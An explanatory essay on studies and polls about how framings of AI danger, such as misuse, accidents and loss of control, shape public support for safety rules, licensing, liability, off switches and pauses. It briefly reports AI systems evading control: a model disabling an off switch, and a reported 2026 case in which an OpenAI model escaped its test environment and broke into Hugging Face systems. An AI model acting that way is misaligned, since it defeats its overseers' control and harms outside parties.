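Engagious also tested an opposing script that was optimistic about AI. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy, or its claim that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. Testing the other side's argument is good practice because voters hear competing messages. But the industry would presumably run its own tests and drop the lines that failed.

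In Britain, *UK Compass* combined real-time dial testing of five policy messages with focus groups and a nationally representative survey of 2,774 adults. It reports that the public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation. The survey measures how common a view is in the wider population, which a dial test cannot do.

### Offering a real petition

A randomised trial can show whether a message changed anything, and a real petition can show whether people act. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups that each read about a different harm, ideally with one group reading nothing, then offer everyone the same petition and record who signs. Signing a petition in a survey is easy, though, and doesn't show that someone would go to a meeting or change their vote.

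Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, proposed a message test because it saw a "mobilization gap" between public worry about AI and public action. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors back projects, it described a plan for eight groups of participants in each country. Different groups would read about harms such as lost jobs, AI in warfare, surveillance and existential risk. The researchers would then measure what people intended to do and whether they took steps such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. Social Change Lab acknowledged that messages that work in an experiment may not work outside it.

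The trial, published in March 2026, involved 3,467 British adults. Secondhand accounts give the results as an index of willingness to act, on which environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, and human extinction lowest at 14. They also report that over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. When one item scores exactly 100, the index probably measures everything else against it. If so, very different results would produce the same scores:

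| Invented figures | Environmental text adds | Extinction text adds | Extinction's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effects | +35 points | +5 points | 14 |
| Small effects | +7 points | +1 point | 14 |

In the first case, choosing the wrong subject would reduce willingness to act by 30 points. In the second, it would reduce it by 6, and a campaigner might reasonably decide that other considerations matter more. Campaigners can't tell these cases apart from the index alone, so they need the underlying percentages.

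Group size also matters. If the British trial kept the planned eight groups, each had about 430 people. With around a quarter of people signing, a comparison of two groups that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of about 8 percentage points. The messages in Battiston and colleagues' experiment changed willingness to sign by less than half that. A trial of this size could therefore distinguish a very strong message from a very weak one, but it could easily rank two middling messages in the wrong order.

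The petition asked for AI regulation in general. Someone who signed after reading about data centres' water use may want limits on data centres and have no opinion about testing advanced models. A message about environmental harm could therefore draw the most signatures and still be a poor way to build support for licensing.

People also don't act most readily on the issues that frighten them most. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, a March 2026 report on an AI protest in London, mentions Social Change Lab research, possibly the same trial, that found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. But the protesters, who had already decided to act, frequently mentioned data centres and water. This is consistent with the index, though the march's supporters included a group that organised demonstrations against data centres the same weekend.

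### Messages that calm people down

The FrameWorks Institute tested messages for a different purpose, and one of its successes was making people less afraid. Its research on how to talk about AI involved 8,255 people and included survey experiments on bias, 100 short interviews, a pilot survey of 250 people and six online discussions with six people in each.

The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. They seemed reassured by this definition and began to talk about AI as something humans control. FrameWorks counts this as progress because it wants people to think about biased decisions in areas such as policing, child welfare and health insurance, and believes fears of a takeover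 get in the way.

A campaigner for a pause would count the same result as a failure. The definition FrameWorks tested also leads people to assume an answer to the question that the loss-of-control frame raises. An AI system doesn't have to be conscious to disable an off switch, and the incident in Engagious' script frightened people because a model had done something its makers did not intend. FrameWorks measured whether the definition corrected mistaken beliefs, such as the idea that AI needs no humans to function. Whether it also made people less willing to support rules to prevent loss of control is an open question.

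FrameWorks researchers also say that people tend to see technology as neutral and helpful, so when AI does harm they blame whoever used it and not the company that made it. People then want to control individual "bad actors" and underestimate the need to regulate the industry. If that's right, stories about criminals and terrorists misusing AI would weaken support for rules on developers. But the finding describes how people already think, and FrameWorks did not test the effect of such stories by randomly giving them to some people. Carro and Lagnado did vary the culprit, and found little sign that people blame a careless developer less when the user is a criminal.

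In the last of its survey experiments, FrameWorks Institute gave one group a text that blamed the rich and powerful for rigging the system and another group a similar text that blamed big corporations. It asked participants whether citizens should be able to sue companies whose AI products cause harm, whether companies should have to evaluate their products for bias every year, and whether a new federal commission should regulate AI. In earlier rounds it also asked about halting AI development at existing companies until an independent ethics assessment was complete. These questions cover liability, evaluations and something like a pause, but the published effects concern only how well people understood AI and its biases.

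Some of those effects suggest that naming a culprit changes how people see a harm. One text used the metaphor of an echo, in which AI repeats society's biases. Another added that the powerful control the technology and that AI echoes their interests. Compared with people who read nothing, readers of the first text agreed 1.75% more that biased generative AI causes harm, and readers of the second agreed 6.5% more. Only the second effect was statistically significant. FrameWorks didn't compare the two texts with each other, so these results don't establish that one worked better.

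Publishing the policy results would help, but it would not settle whether the blame itself raises support. Both "rigged system" texts ended by asking people to demand accountability and regulation of data, so a rise in support could come from that request instead. The last survey also divided 3,379 people among 14 texts and a control group, and about 225 people per group is too few to detect a modest difference between two texts.

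### From everyday harms to safety rules

Seismic's researchers want protection against catastrophic AI, but messages about jobs and children did better in their test. They therefore propose building political support on these everyday worries. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about a teenager's suicide could lead to laws that require safety tests before release and independent audits, make developers liable and protect whistleblowers. Those laws, and the institutions that enforce them, could then also catch models that endanger everyone. They compare this with environmental policy, where campaigns on issues such as air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a single agenda.

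They call the comparison a guide to thinking, not a prediction, and recognise that it may fail. Lawmakers could respond to a suicide by restricting chatbots to adults and consider the problem solved. Industry could portray the campaign as a moral panic.

Brodeur and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for doubt. It suggested that people apply what they read to the policy it most resembles. If so, a message about children should raise support for age limits but might hardly change support for testing the most advanced models.

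This is the most important untested step in the argument, and it would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to see a message about children, a message about extinction or no message, then ask everyone about age limits for chatbots, compulsory testing of all advanced models, developer liability and a pause. If the message about children raised support for the last three policies at least as much as the extinction message did, that would be good evidence for Seismic's strategy. If it raised support only for age limits, campaigners would have to choose between a popular message and the policy they want.

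Seismic also looked for people who need less persuading. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, and used a statistical model to sort them into 20 groups by attitude. It considered two groups especially promising. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily, fear for their own jobs and protest more often than other people. "World Guardians" tend to be older and better off, vote and sign petitions, and worry about AI alongside climate change and war. Sixty percent of World Guardians thought there was too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any group.

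These people would probably be the easiest to mobilise, but they were already worried and active when Seismic found them. A campaign aimed at them could collect many signatures without changing anyone's mind. Seismic tested its messages on a separate sample of Americans, so the test doesn't show which of the 18 messages would work best on either group.

### Does testing manufacture alarm?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, object that tests of this kind manufacture alarm. A group that keeps only the wording that gets the strongest reaction learns that the wording is effective, but not whether it is true. If the group repeats this for several years, the public will hear the most effective description of the danger, which may not be the most accurate.

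Trippenbach and colleagues explain that vivid cases make people think an outcome is more common than it may be. They then recommend using stories of present-day harm to raise the importance of AI as a political issue, "regardless of how common they may be". They describe the effect of a child's suicide as "an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". They believe that the case for existential risk is sound but that most people can't feel its force, so they propose to win support through subjects that people do feel strongly about. A voter moved by such a campaign might reasonably want to know that the campaigners are also worried about existential risk.

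People who run these tests reply that they are not creating the worry. Social Change Lab's proposal points out that polls already find majorities concerned about AI, and Engagious' participants supported safety rules before anybody had convinced them of a catastrophe. On this account, the public lacks a reason to act on what it already thinks. Trippenbach and colleagues add that politicians pay less attention to public opinion when an issue seems unimportant to voters, which leaves the decision to lobbyists. They also note that the technology industry is spending money to elect legislators who will avoid regulation. People who run the tests therefore see choosing words that people respond to as ordinary politics, and argue that refusing to do it would leave the debate to those who do.

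The test results give some support to this reply. The extinction message came last in both Seismic's test and Social Change Lab's, though it should have won if testing simply selected the most alarming claim. FrameWorks' testing led it to recommend calmer language. Engagious found that conservatives weren't persuaded by company leaders' warnings of danger, only by something that had already happened, which suggests that audiences are harder to frighten than the objection implies.

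But the reply doesn't answer the complaint about rare cases. Using a real tragedy to draw attention to a real risk is legitimate only if it doesn't leave people with a false idea of how often such harm happens. Campaigners could check for this in the same survey by asking participants, after they read a message, how common they think the harm is, and comparing the answers with the best available figures. They could then easily see whether a message raises support for a safety rule only among people who overestimate the danger.

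## Polls on specific policies

Ordinary polls measure current opinion, unlike the message tests that campaign groups run to change it. Most polls ask everyone the same question, so they can't show that a description of AI danger changed anyone's mind. But many ask about a specific policy, which few of the experiments on AI warnings did. They also show how much answers change when the question changes. A question about testing for bioweapon risks, for example, introduces a misuse frame before people answer.

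### Required evaluations

Two 2026 polls found that more than 85% of American adults support mandatory safety requirements for AI companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 American adults, found that 89% would make companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share want an independent review before release. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% of adults would make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this. Neither pollster's reported wording blames anyone or describes a particular danger. Because support is already this high, any framing has little room to increase it (a ceiling effect).

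Support is lower when people also hear an objection. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours tighter regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows support for federal oversight ranging from 59% to 78% across eight "framings". The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording of each.

| What voters judged | Danger in the wording | For oversight | Against |
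|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | Bioweapons, and AI evading human control | 78% | 8% |
| A bill making companies run safety tests | "Bad actors" turning AI into a weapon | 71% | 13% |
| More safety review, or more focus on opportunity | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, or light-touch oversight | None named, but a comparison with new drugs | 68% | 20% |
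| Required review, or voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review before release | Unnamed "serious risks", and a comparison with other products | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led ones | Unnamed risks to the public and national security | 62% | 24% |
| Testing by government experts | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks | 59% | 23% |

The eight questions concern different proposals, such as whether companies should have any rules at all and whether federal experts should test their models, so this range is not a framing effect. The danger in the wording doesn't explain the ranking either. Misuse dominates the question with the lowest support, but also the questions that scored 71% and 69%. The loss-of-control frame appears only in the question that scored 78%, which also mentions misuse and had the least attractive alternative.

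The same voters probably answered all eight questions, although the institute's description of its methods mentions split-sample experiments, in which a computer randomly gives each half of the sample a different wording. In the detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026), all 1,007 people answered both the question on mandatory standards and the one on government-led standards. For the other six, the questionnaire marks no restriction on who answered, although it does so elsewhere, for example when only the 823 people who had voted in 2024 said whom they voted for. The results are useful evidence that majorities support oversight across many kinds of question, but they can't show that any one wording raised support.

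Question order may have mattered as well. Testing by government experts, which scored lowest, was the first AI question in the survey. The bill making companies run tests came twenty questions later, after voters had read repeatedly about bioweapons and losing control of AI. Party may also explain some of the gap. Democrats were 16 points more favourable to the bill than to the government's tests, while Republicans were 7 points more favourable. The question about government tests described an arrangement under President Trump, and 94% of the Democrats in the sample disapproved of him, so some of them may have objected to who was doing the testing.

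Undecided voters account for much of the difference between the institute's figures and Quinnipiac's. The bill had 71% in favour and 13% against, so 85% of those with an opinion supported it. The same calculation for Quinnipiac's question gives 91%.

Question order can also frame a policy before respondents reach it. The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the polling firm Bullfinch Group ran for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, lists a question about AI-made weapons and blackmail first. Sixty-three percent thought such uses were possible in the next few years. The next question is whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release. If people answered in that order, they had just thought about AI as a weapon when they reached the policy question. Asking half of them the policy question first would have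 tested the effect of this framing at no extra cost.

### Licensing or a federal agency

Licensing differs from testing because it includes the power to refuse. In Verasight's survey, 80% supported federal authority to block a risky system, nine points fewer than supported an independent review. That is a small drop, given that a review only produces a report, while a block can stop a product that has cost billions of dollars.

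The question closest to licensing comes from another poll by the AI Policy Institute. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% of voters chose an approach in which companies could release new models only after a government board certified that they had dealt with extreme risks. The question used the misuse frame, giving bioweapons and cyberattacks as examples of those risks. Respondents chose from four approaches, which ranged from pausing the technology to leaving companies free. But the winning approach also included security standards and safety measures, and people who wanted only those had no better option.

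In the institute's June poll, after reading that some officials wanted a process like the one for new drugs, 68% of respondents preferred a formal review before release and 20% preferred light-touch oversight. The drug comparison suggests a product that might be faulty, which is closest to the accident frame. It also makes the rule sound familiar, since most people know that medicines need approval, and few would want to abolish that requirement.

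Polls on creating a new agency to regulate AI give seemingly contradictory results. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports similar enthusiasm among voters in political battlegrounds for an agency and a government-designed safety test. But in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 33% picked a new agency like the FDA.

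Navigator let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and 48% picked independent experts outside both government and the industry. AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted none of the bodies on the list. People can want an agency to exist and still trust outside experts more. The word "bipartisan" probably helped in the Harvard poll by easing the fear that the other party will run the agency. Advocates of licensing might therefore gain more support by saying who would judge the applications than by describing the danger more vividly.

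### Liability

Liability has been polled far less than the other three main policies. FrameWorks Institute asked whether citizens should be able to sue AI companies, but its published effects do not include the answers. The June poll covers liability only in its "no regulation" option, which would make users solely responsible for illegal activity and impose no new rules on the makers of AI models.

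Few voters wanted that arrangement. It got 8% when the alternative was mandatory standards and 17% when the alternative was a temporary ban on more powerful AI. Two questions about building data centres used the same words, and it got 6% when the alternative was data centres with safety rules and 21% when the alternative was no local data centres.

An option that puts all responsibility on users fits the misuse frame, so its failure counts a little against FrameWorks' view that people blame whoever used the technology and overlook the company that made it. The evidence is weak, though, because voters who rejected the option may have wanted to hold developers liable or may simply have wanted some regulation. A better question would describe one harm and ask only who should pay for it.

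### Off switches and the pull towards "agree"

In the June poll's best-known result, 86% agreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," and 6% disagreed. Support was similar among Democrats (88%), independents (86%) and Republicans (83%). The poll also found that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

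Unlike most of the institute's policy questions, these included no opposing argument and asked only whether people agreed or disagreed. Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Agreeing is polite, takes less thought than finding an objection, and is tempting when the statement seems to come from somebody who knows more.

Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of respondents would agree with any statement about AI. The other 85% then supplied 71 of the 86 points, which means that about 84% of them agreed with the off switch. If the people who always agree actually hold the same views as everyone else, the poll overstated support by only 2 points. If they have no opinion, genuine support is 71%, which is still a large majority.

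A pollster could measure this pull toward agreement by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, that there is no need for an off switch. In the same example, the 15% would agree with that too, as would the 6% who rejected the original, for a total of 21%. Agreement with the two statements would then add up to 107%, which would be impossible if everyone answered consistently.

The statement does not mention who would build the off switch, who could press it or what would happen to a hospital that relied on the system. Leaving out these details and drawbacks is a bigger problem than respondents' politeness. *The AI Safety Majority* describes three different things an off switch could mean: governments could control access to the specialised chips, companies could withdraw or restrict a model already in use, or somebody could cut the power to a data centre. Voters might support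 one of these and oppose another, but the poll does not measure support for each one separately.

The loss-of-control frame came two questions before the question about the off switch. Voters read that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it, and 84% agreed. That statement makes two claims, so someone who thinks the risk is small but still wants Congress to address it has no accurate answer. It also presents the danger as a fact before the off-switch question.

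Some people apparently want AI kept under control without fearing that it will escape control. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. That is 24 points below support for the off switch in June, although the two polls used different samples. In a September AP-NORC poll, eight in ten adults said the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Many of them may see an off switch as a simple precaution.

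### Pauses and bans

Support for a pause depends more on the alternative than support for any other policy does.

| Poll | What people could choose | For a pause or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Whether to back the Sanders and Casar proposal | More than two-thirds |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Whether to back an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds |
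| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stopping, slowing down, or one of two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same temporary ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% |

The top two rows come from supporters of strict rules. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters, and the progressive news site Common Dreams reported the result. The proposed ban on superintelligence covers systems that could resist a human attempt to shut them down, so it frames the danger as loss of control. The survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, also found nearly three-quarters in favour of slow, heavily regulated development. People who back both may not be contradicting themselves, but they have not said which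 they would choose.

The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between a ban on AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" and an alternative. The ban would last until research proved the systems safe, so it was effectively a pause. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, compared with 21% when the alternative was a set of required safety measures. The same people answered both questions, so at least 42% of the sample backed the ban in the first but not in the second. The institute interprets the 63% more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a demand for prohibition, and the second result supports this interpretation.

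But the comparison between the ban and the guardrails was somewhat uneven. Voters read that the guardrails would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control. The description of the ban named no danger, so voters had to supply their own reason to choose it. A fair test would name the same dangers for both policies, and a test of framing would then vary those dangers.

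Quinnipiac's four options include slowing down as a middle course, which 47% chose for American companies. Another 30% thought the companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly summarises its own September poll as showing that Americans want slower development but not a stop. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, more than half said slowing down would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

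A campaigner could accurately cite Quinnipiac's combined figure of 77% who want to stop or slow AI, while an opponent could point out that 70% do not want a pause. The 30% figure for a pause is more useful for studying frames, because it measures support when people can also choose something milder, and because it leaves plenty of room for a warning to raise that support.

### Does the sponsor matter?

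An organisation that wants stricter rules can choose its poll's questions, wording and headline figure. *The AI Safety Majority* puts its off-switch result on the cover, though that question included no counterargument. But the institute's other questions were tougher than many from pollsters with no stake in the outcome. Quinnipiac and Verasight reported higher support for testing and review than the institute did for any comparable policy.

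Two polls that asked about AI regulation in general, without describing a danger, got similar results despite different sponsors and methods. Navigator Research, which advises progressive politicians and advocates, found that 66% want more regulation and 12% want less. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found in its August 2026 topline report that 68% think the government has done too little to regulate AI and 8% think it has done too much.

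Annenberg uses a probability-based panel, meaning it recruits people at random instead of letting them volunteer. The AI Policy Institute's respondents joined online panels by choice, and the institute gave some answers more weight to make the sample resemble the electorate. Weighting made the results less precise. A purely random sample of 1,007 would have a margin of error of 3.1 points, but the institute reports 4.2, about the same as a random sample of 550. The institute also reports that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got closely matching results.

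Party differences vary a great deal with the question.

| Poll in 2026 | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Favour stricter government regulation of AI | – | 80% | 61% |
| Navigator, October | Want more regulation | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Prefer mandatory standards to no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
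| AI Policy Institute, June | Support a bill requiring safety tests | 71% | 72% | 72% |

The parties differ by 13 to 22 points on questions about regulation, but by 5 points or less on questions about a specific safety rule. Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups also accepted particular rules more readily than "more regulation". Another possible explanation is that the institute's questions gave Republicans little to object to, but this can't account for the whole pattern. Its question on mandatory standards presented no alternative or counterargument, but the one on safety tests included the warning that the bill would slow innovation and give government too much control, and Republicans still supported the bill by 72% to 14%.

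A majority usually still supports a policy after hearing an argument against it. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland, found that people were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but bipartisan majorities still favoured all five domestic regulation proposals in the survey.

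These majorities don't mean that people will vote on the issue. When Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21% chose AI and 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

### Worry and support

People who worry about AI tend to want stricter rules, but this correlation doesn't show that making people worry would make them want those rules. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, Americans who saw more risk and those who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support it.

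Lundgren and Tallberg also found the link with risk in their seven-country survey, but not the link with trust. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it "requires regulation", as were people who knew more about AI, older people, and people with more education or income. Trust in government, trust in technology firms, political ideology, gender and occupation made no significant difference. Differences between the surveys might explain the result on trust, since someone who distrusts the government may accept that AI needs some kind of regulation but still be reluctant to let officials ban it.

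The AI Policy Institute's tables show why such patterns are poor evidence about framing. For each group, they give the share that is more concerned than excited about AI and the level of support for two policies.

| Group | More concerned than excited | Want an off switch | Prefer a temporary ban to no regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47% | 87% | 58% |
| Women | 65% | 85% | 68% |
| Aged 18–34 | 41% | 74% | 64% |
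| Aged 35–49 | 50% | 83% | 53% |
| Aged 50–64 | 53% | 87% | 61% |
| Aged 65 and over | 73% | 94% | 74% |

Women are much more concerned than men. They are no more supportive of an off switch, but their support for a ban is 10 points higher. This comparison suggests that worry increases support only for the harsher policy. Across age groups, though, concern and support for an off switch both rise steadily with age, while support for a ban dips among people aged 35 to 49 and then rises. The dip is small enough to be chance, since each age group has only 200 to 300 people. Even so, people could choose different pairs of groups to argue for or against the claim that fear drives support for a particular policy.

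Worry about AI and support for a rule restricting it could be correlated for three reasons. Worry might cause support. Support might come first, for example when someone who already distrusts big companies hears about AI and finds its dangers easy to believe. Or something else might cause both. Retired people, for example, have no job for AI to improve and may be warier of new technology in general, which would raise both their worry and their support for restrictions even if neither affected the other.

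People who worry about different AI dangers may also differ in other ways that affect their policy views. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so, even though the poll was released after a series of warnings about rogue agents. If people who fear misuse were more likely to favour export controls on AI, that could be because more of them are Republicans. In the June poll, 72% of Republicans supported such controls, compared with 61% of Democrats. Statistical adjustment can remove the influence of traits such as party, age or education, but only if the pollster measured them.

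Even if worry about AI increases support for a policy, that would not prove that a text can. The worry may reflect years of news, work and conversation, while people spend only a minute or two on a text. The pessimistic speech that Battiston and colleagues tested raised support for government action by less than 7 points, and the rise seems to have faded within months. That result is a better guide to what a text can do than any gap in support between worried and unworried voters.

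### Which kinds of regulation people choose

Lundgren and Tallberg avoided part of this problem in their July 2026 study by randomizing whether each proposal put safety or innovation first, who would write the rules and at what level. Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals, three on AI at work, three on policing and three on warfare. Participants evaluated 256,302 proposals in total.

People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and proposals that put innovation first about 44% of the time. This is the 12-point gap, and it understates the preference. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the choice could not reveal a preference and pulled both averages towards 50%. If *p* is the share choosing safety in the pairs where the aims differed, then

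0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.61. When people really had to choose, about six in ten chose safety. By the same calculation, the preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules, each worth about 3 points, come to roughly 53 against 47.

Participants favored safety by a clear but not overwhelming margin, with support far below the 78% and 86% in the American polls. When people rated each proposal on a seven-point scale, even the less popular features scored above the midpoint. Chinese participants gave higher ratings to everything, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to differences in how people use rating scales. Lundgren and Tallberg preferred the forced choice for that reason, and the same differences are a reason to be cautious about simple "agree" answers.

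Participants picked the first proposal 55.8% of the time, nearly 12 points more often than the second. Random assignment cancels out this bias, because safety was as likely to be in the first proposal as in the second. A fixed order would leave the bias in place. In all five of the AI Policy Institute's choices between oversight and a lighter approach, the questionnaire lists oversight second. If voters saw the options in that order and also favoured the first, the poll slightly understated support for oversight.

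The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. People in China also leaned towards safety, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Americans favoured government authority over firms and had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms regulate themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would favour government authority more than people on the right, but found no such difference. They conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation and industry, is badly out of step with public preferences, including those of Americans. This is a fair reading on safety, but the evidence is weaker on who should write the rules. The average preference there was small, and it was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third topics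 that people considered than in the first.

People who saw AI as riskier favoured safety more strongly, but their choices about who should regulate, and at what level, differed much less from other people's. If a warning affected people the way existing worry seems to, it would make them want more safety without steering them towards a particular institution.

Which institution people wanted to regulate AI depended on where it was used, although their preference for safety was almost the same for work, policing and warfare. They favoured government over firms in policing and warfare but had no clear preference between the two in the workplace. They also leaned more towards international rules for warfare than for the other two areas. This is the closest the study comes to steering, but it did not describe the same danger in different ways. People may want a treaty on AI in warfare because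 armies cross borders, regardless of who is to blame for the harm.

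## Incidents, lawmakers and public campaigns

When an AI disaster makes the news, almost everyone hears about it at once, so researchers can't randomly assign some people to miss it. They can only compare polls from before and after. The comparison is fair only if both polls used the same wording, and even then researchers can't separate the effect of the disaster from the effects of other events between the polls.

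### The extinction statement of 2023

Much of the support for AI rules predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction of 30 May 2023. AI Impacts, which keeps a list of American polls, records that 83% of respondents agreed in 2018 that AI requires careful management, and 91% in early 2023. GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), which ran both surveys, found that the share who "totally" agreed also rose.

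Rethink Priorities, a research group, polled 2,444 Americans on 14 April 2023. About half supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, and around seven in ten wanted AI regulated much as the FDA regulates drugs. The statement came out six weeks later, so it could not have created that support.

General concern did rise that year. The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center they felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life went from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The statement was published between these two surveys, but most people's first experience of a chatbot also came in that period.

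A survey question about human extinction gives better evidence that the warning reached the public. YouGov (2023) had asked Britons for six years which threats were most likely to wipe out humanity, and the share naming AI rose by ten points in 2023. The statement promoted this belief, and trying ChatGPT would not obviously lead people to it. However, the question does not cover policy.

The wording of the statement may also have put some people off. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* considers why some Americans rejected it. Some may have thought pandemics and nuclear war were more important than AI, or found the comparison hard to believe. Their answers cannot show whether the comparison made them less worried about AI itself.

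### The deaths of teenagers

In August 2025, news outlets reported a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Trippenbach and colleagues charted Google searches over the four years to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out, but remained very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, and searches for "AI regulation", previously close to zero, rose with them.

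This suggests that one child's death led people to look up regulation when a warning about human extinction had not. But people who search for regulation do not necessarily support it. California's legislature was also passing AI bills in those weeks, which would have prompted searches too. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilisation.

Several pollsters asked Americans the same question before and after the reports.

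| Answer counted | 2025, before the reports | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% | Nearly 40% |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly, "a lot" or "some" (Gallup) | 31% | 27% |

Concern has stood at 50% to 52% in every Pew survey since 2023, a variation within the usual error of such polls (Pew Research Center, 2025; TechSpot, 2026). But Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses fell after two years of gradual improvement, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a rise in the share of Gallup respondents who see more harm than good. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 also found that more Americans expected AI to do harm in daily life and education than a year earlier.

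The teenagers' deaths are probably not the main cause of the loss of trust. In Seismic's message test, women and people over 65 responded most to warnings about children, so their trust should have fallen most if the deaths were the main cause. Gallup found the sharpest drop among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. The job market is another reason for young people to distrust AI. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in June 2026, up from 64% two years earlier.

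Other attitudes were worsening before August 2025. YouGov found that the share of Americans who distrusted AI's accuracy had risen from 43% to 50% within a few months that year. AI use was also growing fast. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool by 2026, up from 50% in November 2024. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found that concern rose three points over a year and excitement rose four, so more exposure does not push opinion in only one direction.

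Few pollsters repeated a question about policy. The Institute for Family Studies, an American group that campaigns on family issues, came closest to doing so. In *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026), it describes polls from June, September and November 2025 on whether Congress should override state AI laws. All three found overwhelming opposition in both parties. Because opposition was already that strong in June, the August reports could have increased it only slightly.

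The reports' effect on lawmakers is easier to see. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology founder, lists what followed the teenagers' deaths. The AI companion company Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats. California passed SB 243, the first state law on companion chatbots, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The California bill dates from January 2025, before Raine's death, so that death could not have prompted it, though Sewell Setzer's earlier death may have influenced it.

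All of these measures concern children and chatbots, and none requires powerful models to be licensed or tested for dangerous abilities. Brodeur and colleagues found hints of the same narrow response in their experiment.

### The summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is the closest a real event has come to the loss-of-control frame, because nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in and the victim was an outsider. It also fits the accident frame, since a developer is responsible for its test environments.

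Searches found no polls that used the same question about a safety policy shortly before and shortly after the news broke. The AI Policy Institute's June poll would make a good baseline if the institute repeated it. A pollster who was already interviewing people when the news broke could also compare those who answered the day before with those who answered the day after, which would leave little time for other events to affect the results. People who respond late to a survey tend to differ from those who respond early, but a pollster can correct for some of that.

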